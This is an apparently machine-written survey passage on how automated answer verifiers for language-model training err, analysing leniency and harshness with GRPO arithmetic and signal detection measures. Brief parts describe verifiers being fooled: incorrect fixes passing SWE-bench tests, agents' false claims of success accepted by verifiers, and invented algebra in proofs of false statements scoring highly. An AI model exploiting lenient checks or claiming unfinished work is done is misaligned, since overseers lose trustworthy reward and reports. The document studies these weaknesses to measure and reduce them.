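# False acceptance and false rejection in automated answer verifiers

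## Answer verifiers, their two errors and what leniency means

An answer verifier is a program or a model that decides whether an answer to a question is correct. Benchmarks use verifiers to score language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers also use verifiers to train these models. In training, the model attempts a question several times, the verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong answer and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one.

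For mathematics, developers have mostly used short programs that compare the model's final answer with a stored reference answer. These programs work badly in medicine, science and open-ended writing. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), describes how a second language model often judges the answers in those areas. Such a judge might accept answers too easily. Testing for this requires examining separately how often the verifier errs, in which direction it errs, and whether the model in training can learn to cause the errors, because a single accuracy figure doesn't adequately measure any of these.

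### One question and three kinds of checker

A model is asked "What is one eighth of 12?" and answers 1.5. The reference answer, which is the stored answer assumed to be correct, is 3/2.

A rule-based verifier extracts that final answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. If it only checks whether the two strings match, it rejects 1.5, but if it first converts both to numbers, it accepts. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four rule-based verifiers, one of which tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with a small tolerance, then a symbolic comparison by a computer algebra program. Each added rule covers another way of writing a right answer, but some ways always remain. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give two examples of equivalent answers, 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A program can match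 these only if it identifies the question as one about angles or times.

A model-based verifier with a reference answer is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer (3/2) and the answer being checked (1.5), and judges whether the two answers agree. For example, the prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to act as a "rigorous mathematics expert" and to overlook differences such as those between a fraction and its decimal form, 2/4 and 1/2, or x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1). It also tells the model to be strict about numerical values and signs. Discriminative verifiers return a verdict at once, while generative verifiers write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid verifier that uses the language model only when a rule-based program rejects an answer.

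Without a reference answer, a model-based verifier has only the question and the answer 1.5. It has to calculate an eighth of 12 itself or check the response line by line. That is easy here, but on a question the verifier could not solve, it has much less evidence for judging the response, and a wrong answer at the end of a fluent derivation can look much like a right one.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

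Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model, called the policy, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Earlier methods scored responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of RLVR into four steps. The policy produces a group of answers to the same question. The verifier scores each answer, typically 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that answer scored than its group. Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),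 the report on a widely copied reasoning model, describes groups of 16 answers.

The usual way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains another network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

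Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy does not change. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero in these cases. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that the policy needs both a success to imitate and a failure to move away from. They prove that if the verifier accepts k answers out of G, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split.

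Unanimous groups are common. If each of the policy's G attempts at a question is independent and has a chance p of being accepted, the chance of a unanimous group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this is less than 1% when p is 50% and 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones.

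GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers when the verifier's verdicts are unanimous, even if they are wrong, so a single error can have a large effect. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a correct verifier rejects them all and the group provides no signal. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that wrong answer receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If exactly one answer is right and the verifier rejects it, the group again provides no signal, and the policy learns nothing from its only success on the question. If two are right and the verifier rejects one of them, that correct answer gets the same negative advantage as the six wrong ones.

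### Error rates, precision and Youden's J

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators and need not add up to any fixed total. Statisticians and most of the RLVR literature call them the false positive and false negative rates.

Precision is something else again, the share of accepted answers that are right. It matters in training because accepted answers are the ones that training reinforces. If a share p of the policy's answers is right, then

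precision = p × (1 − false rejection rate) / [p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate]

A verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on the policy's accuracy as well as the verifier's error rates. Suppose a verifier with both error rates at 10% checks 1,000 answers from a policy that is right 20% of the time. It accepts 180 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so its precision is 180 out of 260, or 69%. If the policy is right 80% of the time, the same verifier accepts 720 of the 800 right answers and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, and its precision is 97%.

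Precision is hard to compare across test sets because it depends on the share of right answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) drew samples from two versions of VerifyBench, a collection of human-labelled responses for testing verifiers. Right answers made up 49.3% of the standard sample and 24.0% of the harder one. A verifier with both error rates at 10% on each sample would have a precision of 90% on the first and 74% on the second. Huang and colleagues included a baseline that guesses at random, whose precision is roughly the share of right answers in the test set. It averaged 0.17, and was 0.07 on one dataset, because they tested on answers that a rule-based verifier had already rejected, and few of those were right.

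Youden's J does not have this problem. It is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, or equally 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The verifier with two 10% error rates has J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 whichever policy produced the answers. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information, and below zero it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Rad and colleagues show that J governs the pace and direction of learning when errors are random. But J depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it does not show which is higher. J is 0.8 both for a verifier that accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, and for one that rejects every wrong answer and 20% of right ones.

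### Leniency is not inaccuracy

To recover the direction, researchers have borrowed signal detection theory from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli. The theory supposes that each answer gives the verifier some amount of evidence that it is correct. Right answers give more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The verifier accepts whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. Its criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who studied when models choose to use a tool, give the standard estimators, which for a verifier become:

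d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. The verifier with two 10% error rates has d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. A verifier with a negative c is lenient, meaning it leans toward acceptance, and one with a positive c is harsh. The criterion c is zero exactly when the two error rates are equal, however high or low they are.

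Some invented verifiers show how the measures come apart:

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | −2.58 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh but accurate | 80% | 1% | 0.79 | 3.17 | +0.74 |
| Lenient but accurate | 99% | 20% | 0.79 | 3.17 | −0.74 |

The verifier that accepts everything and the coin-flipper are equally useless because neither has any sensitivity, but the first is as lenient as possible and the second has no lean. Defining leniency as making many errors would group them together. The harsh verifier rejects one in five right answers, but an answer it accepts is very probably right. It distinguishes right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as its lenient mirror image and differs only in its threshold.

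The value of −2.58 includes a correction because z(100%) is infinite. The usual log-linear correction adds half an acceptance to each count and one answer to each total, and the figure assumes 100 right and 100 wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction in a study of language models that audit another model's recommendations. It counts rejection as the positive response, so a negative c in its tables indicates harshness rather than leniency.

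Their results show a clear case of a moving threshold. The auditors caught at least 99% of planted errors throughout, but the most susceptible auditor went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% as the account of how a recommendation had come about grew longer and more detailed. A score that counted only caught errors would not have shown this change. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which measured how readily models give way when a user disputes their answer, reports an even clearer case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro had a sensitivity of 1.724 both when the user claimed authority and when the user merely persisted, but its criterion was 0.725 under the claim of authority and −0.074 under persistence. The model distinguished justified from unjustified objections equally well in both situations but conceded far more often in one of them.

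A bias toward accepting or rejecting answers lowers J even when sensitivity stays the same. With d′ = 2.56, J is 0.8 at c = 0 and falls to 0.60 when the criterion moves one unit in either direction. A low J may therefore come from a verifier that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or from one that can but has a badly placed threshold. Moving the threshold would help only the second.

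One weakness of the criterion, which Dong and colleagues stress, is that its value depends on the mix of examples in the test set. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, and the wrong answers are so absurd that it accepts only 1% of them, c is +0.52 and the verifier looks harsh. If the wrong answers are near misses and the same verifier accepts 30% of them, c is −0.38 and it looks lenient. Comparing the criteria of two verifiers is therefore fair when both judged the same answers, but differences across benchmarks mostly reflect the benchmarks themselves.

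The estimators also assume that the evidence varies as much for right answers as for wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption, and a measure of sensitivity that doesn't assume bell curves, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold changes. But drawing the curve requires graded confidence scores, and a verifier that outputs only yes or no gives just one point on it.

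A verifier's apparent leniency or harshness may also come from a bias toward a particular word. A verifier that tends to answer "yes" will look lenient if the question is "Is this answer correct?" and harsh if it is "Is this answer wrong?" Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for this bias in their tool-use task by adding reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" In four of the models, a preference for the word "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act. The other twelve stayed reluctant after the correction, so the threshold was real in most cases, but the bias was common enough that verifiers should be checked for it.

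### Why counts of errors cannot show a lean

Comparing the number of false acceptances with the number of false rejections doesn't show whether a verifier is lenient, because both counts depend on how many of the answers are right and how many are wrong. The verifier with two 10% error rates is neither lenient nor harsh. Among 1,000 answers from the policy that is right 20% of the time, it makes 80 false acceptances and 20 false rejections, so it looks lenient by four to one. With the policy that is right 80% of the time, the counts swap and it looks harsh by four to one.

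Error counts can even make a harsh verifier look lenient. A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones is harsh (c = +0.22), but on the weaker policy's answers it makes 40 false rejections and 80 false acceptances. A researcher who subtracted the number of right answers from the number accepted would get a surplus of 40 and conclude that the verifier was lenient.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 cases in which a verifier of scientific computing tasks wrongly accepted three invalid outputs and wrongly rejected six valid ones. Whether these counts make the verifier lenient or harsh depends on how many of the outputs were valid. If 800 were valid, both error rates would be 0.75% and the verifier would be neither. With 1,000 valid outputs it would be lenient, and with 600 it would be harsh.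 Similarly, a claim that most of a verifier's mistakes are false acceptances doesn't establish that it is lenient, because this may be true of any verifier when the questions are hard enough.

### What counts as correct

Every figure so far depends on knowing which answers are right. That is easy when the question asks for one eighth of 12. For other questions, what counts as right is partly a decision, and changing that decision turns correct verdicts into errors.

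Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through the four rule-based verifiers. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and some verifiers accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. That rejection is clearly an error, but others are arguable. Xin scores each verifier only on the forms it claims to handle, so refusing an answer with units, or one inside the box that mathematical typesetting puts around a final result, doesn't count as an error if the verifier's designer never promised to handle that form. This is a sensible way to assign blame for a software fault, but in training, the policy still receives no reward for a right answer. Crashes can have the same effect. One of the four verifiers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, and a training program that scores a missing verdict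 as zero turns each of them into a false rejection.

A response can also be mathematically equal to the reference answer without answering the question. If the question is "Factor x² − 1", a response of x² − 1 equals the reference but isn't factored. The same problem arises if the response to "Simplify 2/4" is 2/4. A verifier that compares the two expressions without seeing the question cannot detect this, which is one reason to include the question in its input, as Huang and colleagues did for the specially trained verifiers they tested.

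The reference answer may be wrong. The human labels in VerifyBench record whether a response agrees with the reference, so a verifier that accepts a correct answer when the reference is wrong is counted as making a false acceptance. Verifiers that work without a reference are the most exposed to this problem, because they cannot use the reference to match its error.

A verifier that accepts approximate answers needs a tolerance. The three-stage verifier in Xin's audit accepts numbers that differ from the reference by up to one part in ten thousand. When Xin tried answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all of them from there up. If the reference is 10,000, then 10,001 is an excellent answer for a distance measured in metres but a wrong one for the number of ways to arrange some objects. In the audit of scientific computing tasks, two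 of the three false acceptances were circuit outputs that were one unit off but still within tolerance. All six false rejections involved identical surfaces built from different polygon meshes. A tolerance is one of the most literal forms of a criterion, because widening it makes the verifier reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones.

*DAPO* avoids much of this by changing the questions. It uses a language model to rewrite problems so that the answer is a whole number, which a program can check without ambiguity. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. This removes most disputes over format, but it also means a policy can reach the reference answer from a wrong solution. For example, (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √3)/3 are different numbers, but both give 8.

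People disagree most about right answers that come from faulty reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* depended on the final answer and the format of the response and placed no constraint on the reasoning, so a verifier of that type accepts the 1/4, as intended. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a model scores each step of the solution, and there the crossing-out could lower the score. Gupta and Joshi treat this as the designer's choice. Accepting a correct answer reached by flawed steps is a false acceptance if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. The usual standard in RLVR is the final answer, and under that standard it is not an error.

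The choice of standard alone can change whether a verifier appears lenient. Suppose a verifier judges final answers perfectly, and a policy produces 100 responses with right final answers, 15 of them reached by faulty reasoning, and 100 with wrong ones. If only the final answer has to be right, both of the verifier's error rates are zero. If the reasoning must also be valid, 115 responses are wrong and the verifier has accepted 15 of them. Its false acceptance rate is then 13% and its false rejection rate is still zero, so it appears lenient even though its verdicts are the same.

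## Whether model-based verifiers accept too readily

The clearest evidence that language models are lenient verifiers comes from a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi, who quote these rates in their survey, don't name the language model or say whose answers it judged or whether it had a reference answer. The rule-based verifier can't have been the standard for which answers were right, because it would then have had no false rejections.

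With these rates, the language model has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.41 and a criterion (c) of −0.28, so it is lenient. Its larger problem is that it was bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. If its threshold moved to the point where the two error rates are equal, both would be about 24%, and J would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52. The model also rejected more right answers than the rule-based verifier did, which leniency cannot explain.

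The evidence is stronger that rule-based verifiers reject too many right answers. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues found that these verifiers rejected 14% of right answers in mathematics on average. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted in mathematics were right, and that the verifiers rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers to general science questions.

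### A harsh reward model

AceMath-7B-RM, an Nvidia reward model that scores mathematical solutions, errs mostly by rejecting correct solutions, the opposite of the language model on MATH-500. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) set aside a fifth of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, which gave them about 1,494 correct solutions. They changed numbers in half of these to make them wrong and left the rest unchanged. The reward model scored each solution without a reference answer, and solutions that scored above a cutoff counted as accepted. It accepted 2.0% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

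That gives AceMath-7B-RM a d′ of 2.33 and a c of +0.89. Its J of 0.59 is not far from the language model's 0.50 on MATH-500, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones much better, because its threshold is badly placed. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, both of its error rates would be about 12% and its J would be 0.76.

The 2.0% false acceptance rate is probably too favorable. GSM8K is much easier than MATH-500, and changing a number in a correct solution often leaves inconsistent steps, which are probably easier to notice than a policy's own mistakes. The 39.2% false rejection rate doesn't have this problem, because the correct solutions were not altered. False acceptance would have to rise from 2% to 39% to match it, so the artificial errors alone are unlikely to explain why the verifier leans toward rejection. The cutoff might explain it, since a reward model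 produces a continuous score and whoever sets the cutoff decides how much evidence is enough to accept a solution.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured two more reward models in the same way. Llama3.1-8B-ORM, also on GSM8K, accepted 21.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of right ones, so it was mildly harsh. RM-Mistral-7B judged programs, half of them with bugs the researchers had planted. It was lenient and not much better than chance, accepting 53% of the buggy programs and rejecting 23.3% of the correct ones.

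### One model, two leans

Human labels are a firmer basis than altered solutions for judging whether verifiers accept too readily. Two benchmarks with human labels are called VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* (2025), by Yan and colleagues, has a standard sample and a harder one, and was the source of the earlier example about precision. It tests verifiers with and without a reference answer and concludes that the reference is important.

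Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built the other *VerifyBench*, which says more about the direction of errors. It has 3,989 questions at university or competition level in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all answered by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Two people labelled each answer against the reference and another reviewed their labels. The verifiers also received the reference. Li and colleagues report accuracy and the share of right answers accepted, but not the false acceptance rate. Since they put the share of right answers at 45%, it can be worked out:

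false acceptance rate = 1 − (accuracy − 0.45 × share of right answers accepted) / 0.55

The results are approximate and would shift by a few points if the share of right answers were slightly different, but the directions below would stay the same.

Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, judged the same full responses from QwQ-32B twice, using the same prompt but different limits on the length of its verdict. When it had to answer within 8 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it rejected 6% of right answers and accepted about 25% of wrong ones. When it could write up to 4,000 tokens, it rejected 24% of right answers and accepted about 12% of wrong ones. Its criterion moved from −0.43 (lenient) to +0.23 (harsh). In mathematics, the share of right answers it accepted fell from 92% to 48%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 78.2% to 77.9%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed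 the effect of verdict length.

Letting a verifier write more does not always make it stricter. With the longer allowance, Qwen2.5-32B's false acceptance rate rose from about 13% to about 25%, and its false rejection rate fell from 16% to 12%. Li and colleagues give results on full responses for twelve combinations of a general-purpose model and a verdict length, of which nine are lenient and three are harsh.

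The study describes verifiers trained specially for the job as strict, tending to miss valid variants of an answer. This fits the xVerify models. The 8-billion-parameter version rejected 15% of right answers and accepted about 6% of wrong ones. Most of these false rejections were in mathematics, where it rejected 44% of right answers, against 9% in biology, 7% in physics and 3.5% in chemistry. But the other two trained verifiers in the study were lenient. One, general-verify, accepted about a third of wrong answers and rejected 7% of right ones. The other, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted about 22% of wrong answers and rejected 14% of right ones.

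### Disagreement is weak evidence of a lean

Most of the samples on which verifiers disagreed turned out to be wrong, which Gupta and Joshi offer as a further sign that language models over-accept. The way VerifierBench was built shows why this is hard to interpret. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 judged each response against its reference, and the researchers discarded those on which all the verifiers agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and the samples on which its verdicts agreed went into a training pool. People labelled the samples still in dispute, which make up most of the test set. After some balancing, the test set has about four right answers for every six wrong ones.

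Most disputed answers can be wrong even if neither verifier is lenient. For example, two verifiers that each accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, with independent errors, will disagree on 18% of the answers in each group. If 60% of all answers are wrong, 60% of the disputed ones will be too. Sending only disputed answers to humans can also hide a bias. Humans never see a wrong answer that every verifier accepts, so if language models do share a tendency to accept, they won't see the errors that result.

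A similar difficulty arises when a language model is compared with a rule-based verifier, which can reject correct answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of 400 responses in which a strict symbolic verifier and a judge with 8 billion parameters disagreed on 59. In all 59 cases the judge accepted and the symbolic verifier rejected. When OpenAI's gpt-5.5 served as the judge, about 68% of such disagreements occurred because the symbolic verifier had failed to parse or match a correct answer, or because the reference was defective. The remaining third is still a problem, and the paper observes that language models credit unfinished work. But a study that took the symbolic verifier as the truth would have counted all of these disagreements as false acceptances.

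In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model alongside a rule-based program to decide which answers in their tests were correct. The model recognizes correct answers that the program would have missed. However, any wrong answer the model accepts is labelled correct, and a verifier that also accepts it is scored as right.

### Verification without a reference

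Language models lean most strongly toward acceptance when they have no reference answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, check their own solutions to problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad questions with known answers. The models accepted 87.5% and 91.2% of the wrong solutions, respectively. Other figures in the study imply that they rejected only about 0.5% and 0.2% of the right ones.

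For Qwen3-4B, this gives a d′ of 1.40, nearly the same as for the language model on MATH-500. Its criterion is −1.85 instead of −0.28, and its J is 0.12 instead of 0.50. If the bell-curve assumptions hold at a criterion this extreme, the two verifiers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones equally well, and the difference in J comes entirely from the threshold.

The prompt probably explains much of this leniency. Xu and colleagues asked the model to look for an error, rather than to judge whether the solution was correct, and counted the solution as accepted if it found none. A model that checks carelessly finds no error and so accepts the solution. They chose this prompt because they wanted rejections they could trust, and 96% to 97% of the rejected solutions were wrong. The result is weak evidence of how lenient the same models would be if asked simply whether a solution is correct.

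Models also accept their own wrong answers too readily in medicine. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. It reports that the odds of a wrong verdict are 56 times higher when the answer is wrong than when it is right. This odds ratio is more useful than a count of errors because it compares the two error rates directly, and it equals 1 when they are the same. For example, a verifier that rejects 2% of right answers would have to accept 53% of wrong ones to reach a ratio of 56. The bias toward acceptance was also strongest where verification was least reliable.

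A verifier for computer-use agents has to judge from screenshots and the agent's own account whether a task is finished. *OSReward* (2026) reports three false acceptances for every false rejection across the verifiers it tested, and about two for the strongest. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks. These counts alone don't establish leniency, because they depend on how many runs failed, but the paper also shows that most verifiers recognised a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. For the strongest few, the two shares were close, despite their two-to-one error ratio. The rest relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and tended to miss failures that ended with a claim of success.

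*SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, reports only error counts. False acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of its three best judges. The paper interprets this as a "default accept" bias, though a share of errors alone cannot establish one. Some of the false rejections involved uncommon notation that a computer algebra program handled easily. People usually expect this kind of mistake from rule-based verifiers.

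### Rubrics and written proofs

In medicine and science, a judge often works through a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and gives a verdict on each item. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical items and wrongly refused 6.8%. On science items, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly refused 4.4%. It therefore wrongly credited more than it wrongly refused in both fields, though the gap was small in medicine. The correct verdicts were set by a panel of frontier models, so if the panel also accepted too readily, some of the judge's false acceptances were counted as correct and its real false acceptance rate is higher. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judges scored between 56% and 85%, compared with 50% for guessing, when each judge's accuracy on right items was averaged with its accuracy on wrong items.

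*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) avoids relying on a panel by using short answers to science questions, written so that the researchers knew which of ten elements each one contained. The judge credited an absent element 10.4% of the time and missed a present one 0.1% of the time, so it leaned strongly toward acceptance but was otherwise accurate. Judges from the same model family had made almost no errors on an earlier version, so the researchers made the answers harder, and the lean became visible only then.

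Written proofs are even harder to judge because there may be no final answer to compare. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave language models a proof, a correct proof of the same statement and the human graders' rubric. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades for solutions to olympiad problems. On a sample of 200, two inexpensive open models agreed with the human pass or fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both frontier models at the time.

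On the full 1,000 proofs, Grayzel combined three inexpensive judges. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the proofs that humans had passed. Precision was highest, at 85.5%, when all three judges had to agree on a pass, so humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three accepted. These figures don't establish whether the judges lean towards accepting or rejecting, because they don't include the false acceptance rate. They do show that changing the voting rule can make the same judges stricter after they have given their verdicts.

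GPT-OSS-120B, one of the inexpensive judges that did well for Grayzel, did badly in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of proof quality. The researchers tried it along with two other smaller models and found them either too inaccurate or biased in favour of proofs by certain models. They gave up on using language models to judge correctness. A single criterion doesn't describe a verifier with such a bias well, because the verifier may be lenient with one policy and harsh with another.

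*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, provides the most worrying evidence about frontier models. Some of its questions ask for a proof of a false statement. When a solver invented algebraic facts to complete such a proof, nearly every frontier judge gave it 0.9 out of 1. When a solver instead gave a valid counterexample, judges took marks off, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one of these answers the same 0.9. These are individual cases, not rates, and questions with false statements are unusual, but changing the acceptance threshold will not fix a verifier that makes both mistakes.

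Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other. Their main statistic penalises a grade two points too high as much as one two points too low, so it measures the size of errors but not their direction. They also cite about 90.4% agreement between human graders in competitions with pass or fail marking. At that level, a difference of a few percentage points between a verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates on proofs could come from the human graders rather than the verifier.

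### What decides the direction

The table compares some of the model-based verifiers whose false acceptance and false rejection rates are both known. The rows differ in their questions, how the wrong answers arose and who decided which answers were correct, so small differences in c between studies mean little.

| Verifier and task | Reference answer | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
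| Language model, MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | Not stated | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1.41 | −0.28 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K (El Mansouri and colleagues) | No | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.33 | +0.89 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K (El Mansouri and colleagues) | No | 21.6% | 32.4% | 1.24 | +0.16 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programs (El Mansouri and colleagues) | No | 53% | 23.3% | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short verdict (Li and colleagues) | Yes | about 25% | 6.3% | 2.2 | −0.4 |
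| Qwen2.5-7B, long verdict (Li and colleagues) | Yes | about 12% | 24.1% | 1.9 | +0.2 |
| xVerify-8B, short verdict (Li and colleagues) | Yes | about 6% | 14.5% | 2.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, own olympiad solutions (Xu and colleagues) | No | 87.5% | about 0.5% | 1.4 | −1.85 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics (Gupta and Joshi) | Rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% | 2.76 | −0.11 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics (Gupta and Joshi) | Rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% | 2.56 | −0.43 |
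| Checklist judge, science answers (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*) | Checklist | 10.4% | 0.1% | 4.35 | −0.9 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a set of rules or a language model. There is good evidence that what it checks matters. Rules that match a final answer against a reference err toward rejecting right answers, but rules that check something short of correctness err toward accepting wrong ones. For example, a program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong on an untested input. Xu and colleagues found that the public tests of three programming benchmarks accepted between 9% and 18% of wrong programs written by the two Qwen3 models. On a set of logic puzzles, a rule-based check of format and basic constraints accepted 65% of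 one model's wrong solutions and 44% of the other's. Neither kind of check can reject a right answer if every right answer meets its conditions.

Gupta and Joshi's case that the builder matters rests mainly on tests written by language models. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs, and its existing tests are too permissive. In one study they cite, an attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. A language model then wrote new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of these were defective and rejected the correct reference fix.

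The reason may not be who wrote the tests. The new tests were meant to catch fixes that the old ones had wrongly accepted, and people writing tests for that purpose might also make them too strict. The 61.9% is also not comparable to the error rates in the table, because it is the share of defective tests, not the share of correct programs rejected. A fairer comparison would give people and language models the same instructions and run both sets of tests on the same programs.

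The survey's conclusion also doesn't account for how a verdict is obtained. When Qwen2.5-7B was allowed to write more, its tendency toward false acceptance or false rejection reversed, even though the builder, task and answers stayed the same. Grayzel's judges became stricter under a different voting rule, and a new cutoff could make a reward model stricter or more lenient. Training can also shift the threshold. Liu and colleagues generated examples to keep CompassVerifier from being too strict about format or too tolerant of mistakes in fluent answers. Builders matter because they make these choices, but two verifiers from the same builder can easily lean in opposite directions.

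Gupta and Joshi go too far, though, in disregarding the type of verifier. General-purpose language models that state a verdict in words are clearly lenient more often than harsh. Leniency appears in mathematics, science, medicine and computer use, with and without references, and in three quarters of the combinations that Li and colleagues tested. The clearest harsh cases are a reward model with a cutoff, one family of specially trained verifiers and two Qwen2.5 models allowed to write at length. Without other information, it is reasonable to expect a general-purpose language model to be a lenient verifier, but exceptions are frequent enough that both error rates need to be measured with the prompt, verdict length and cutoff that training will use.

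## Whether scale makes verifiers more lenient

Even a careful measurement of both error rates may become inaccurate as models become more capable. There is good evidence that verifiers without a reference answer accept more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Making the verifier larger mostly reduces false rejection and has no consistent effect on false acceptance. Letting it reason for longer before each verdict can make it more lenient or stricter.

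### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

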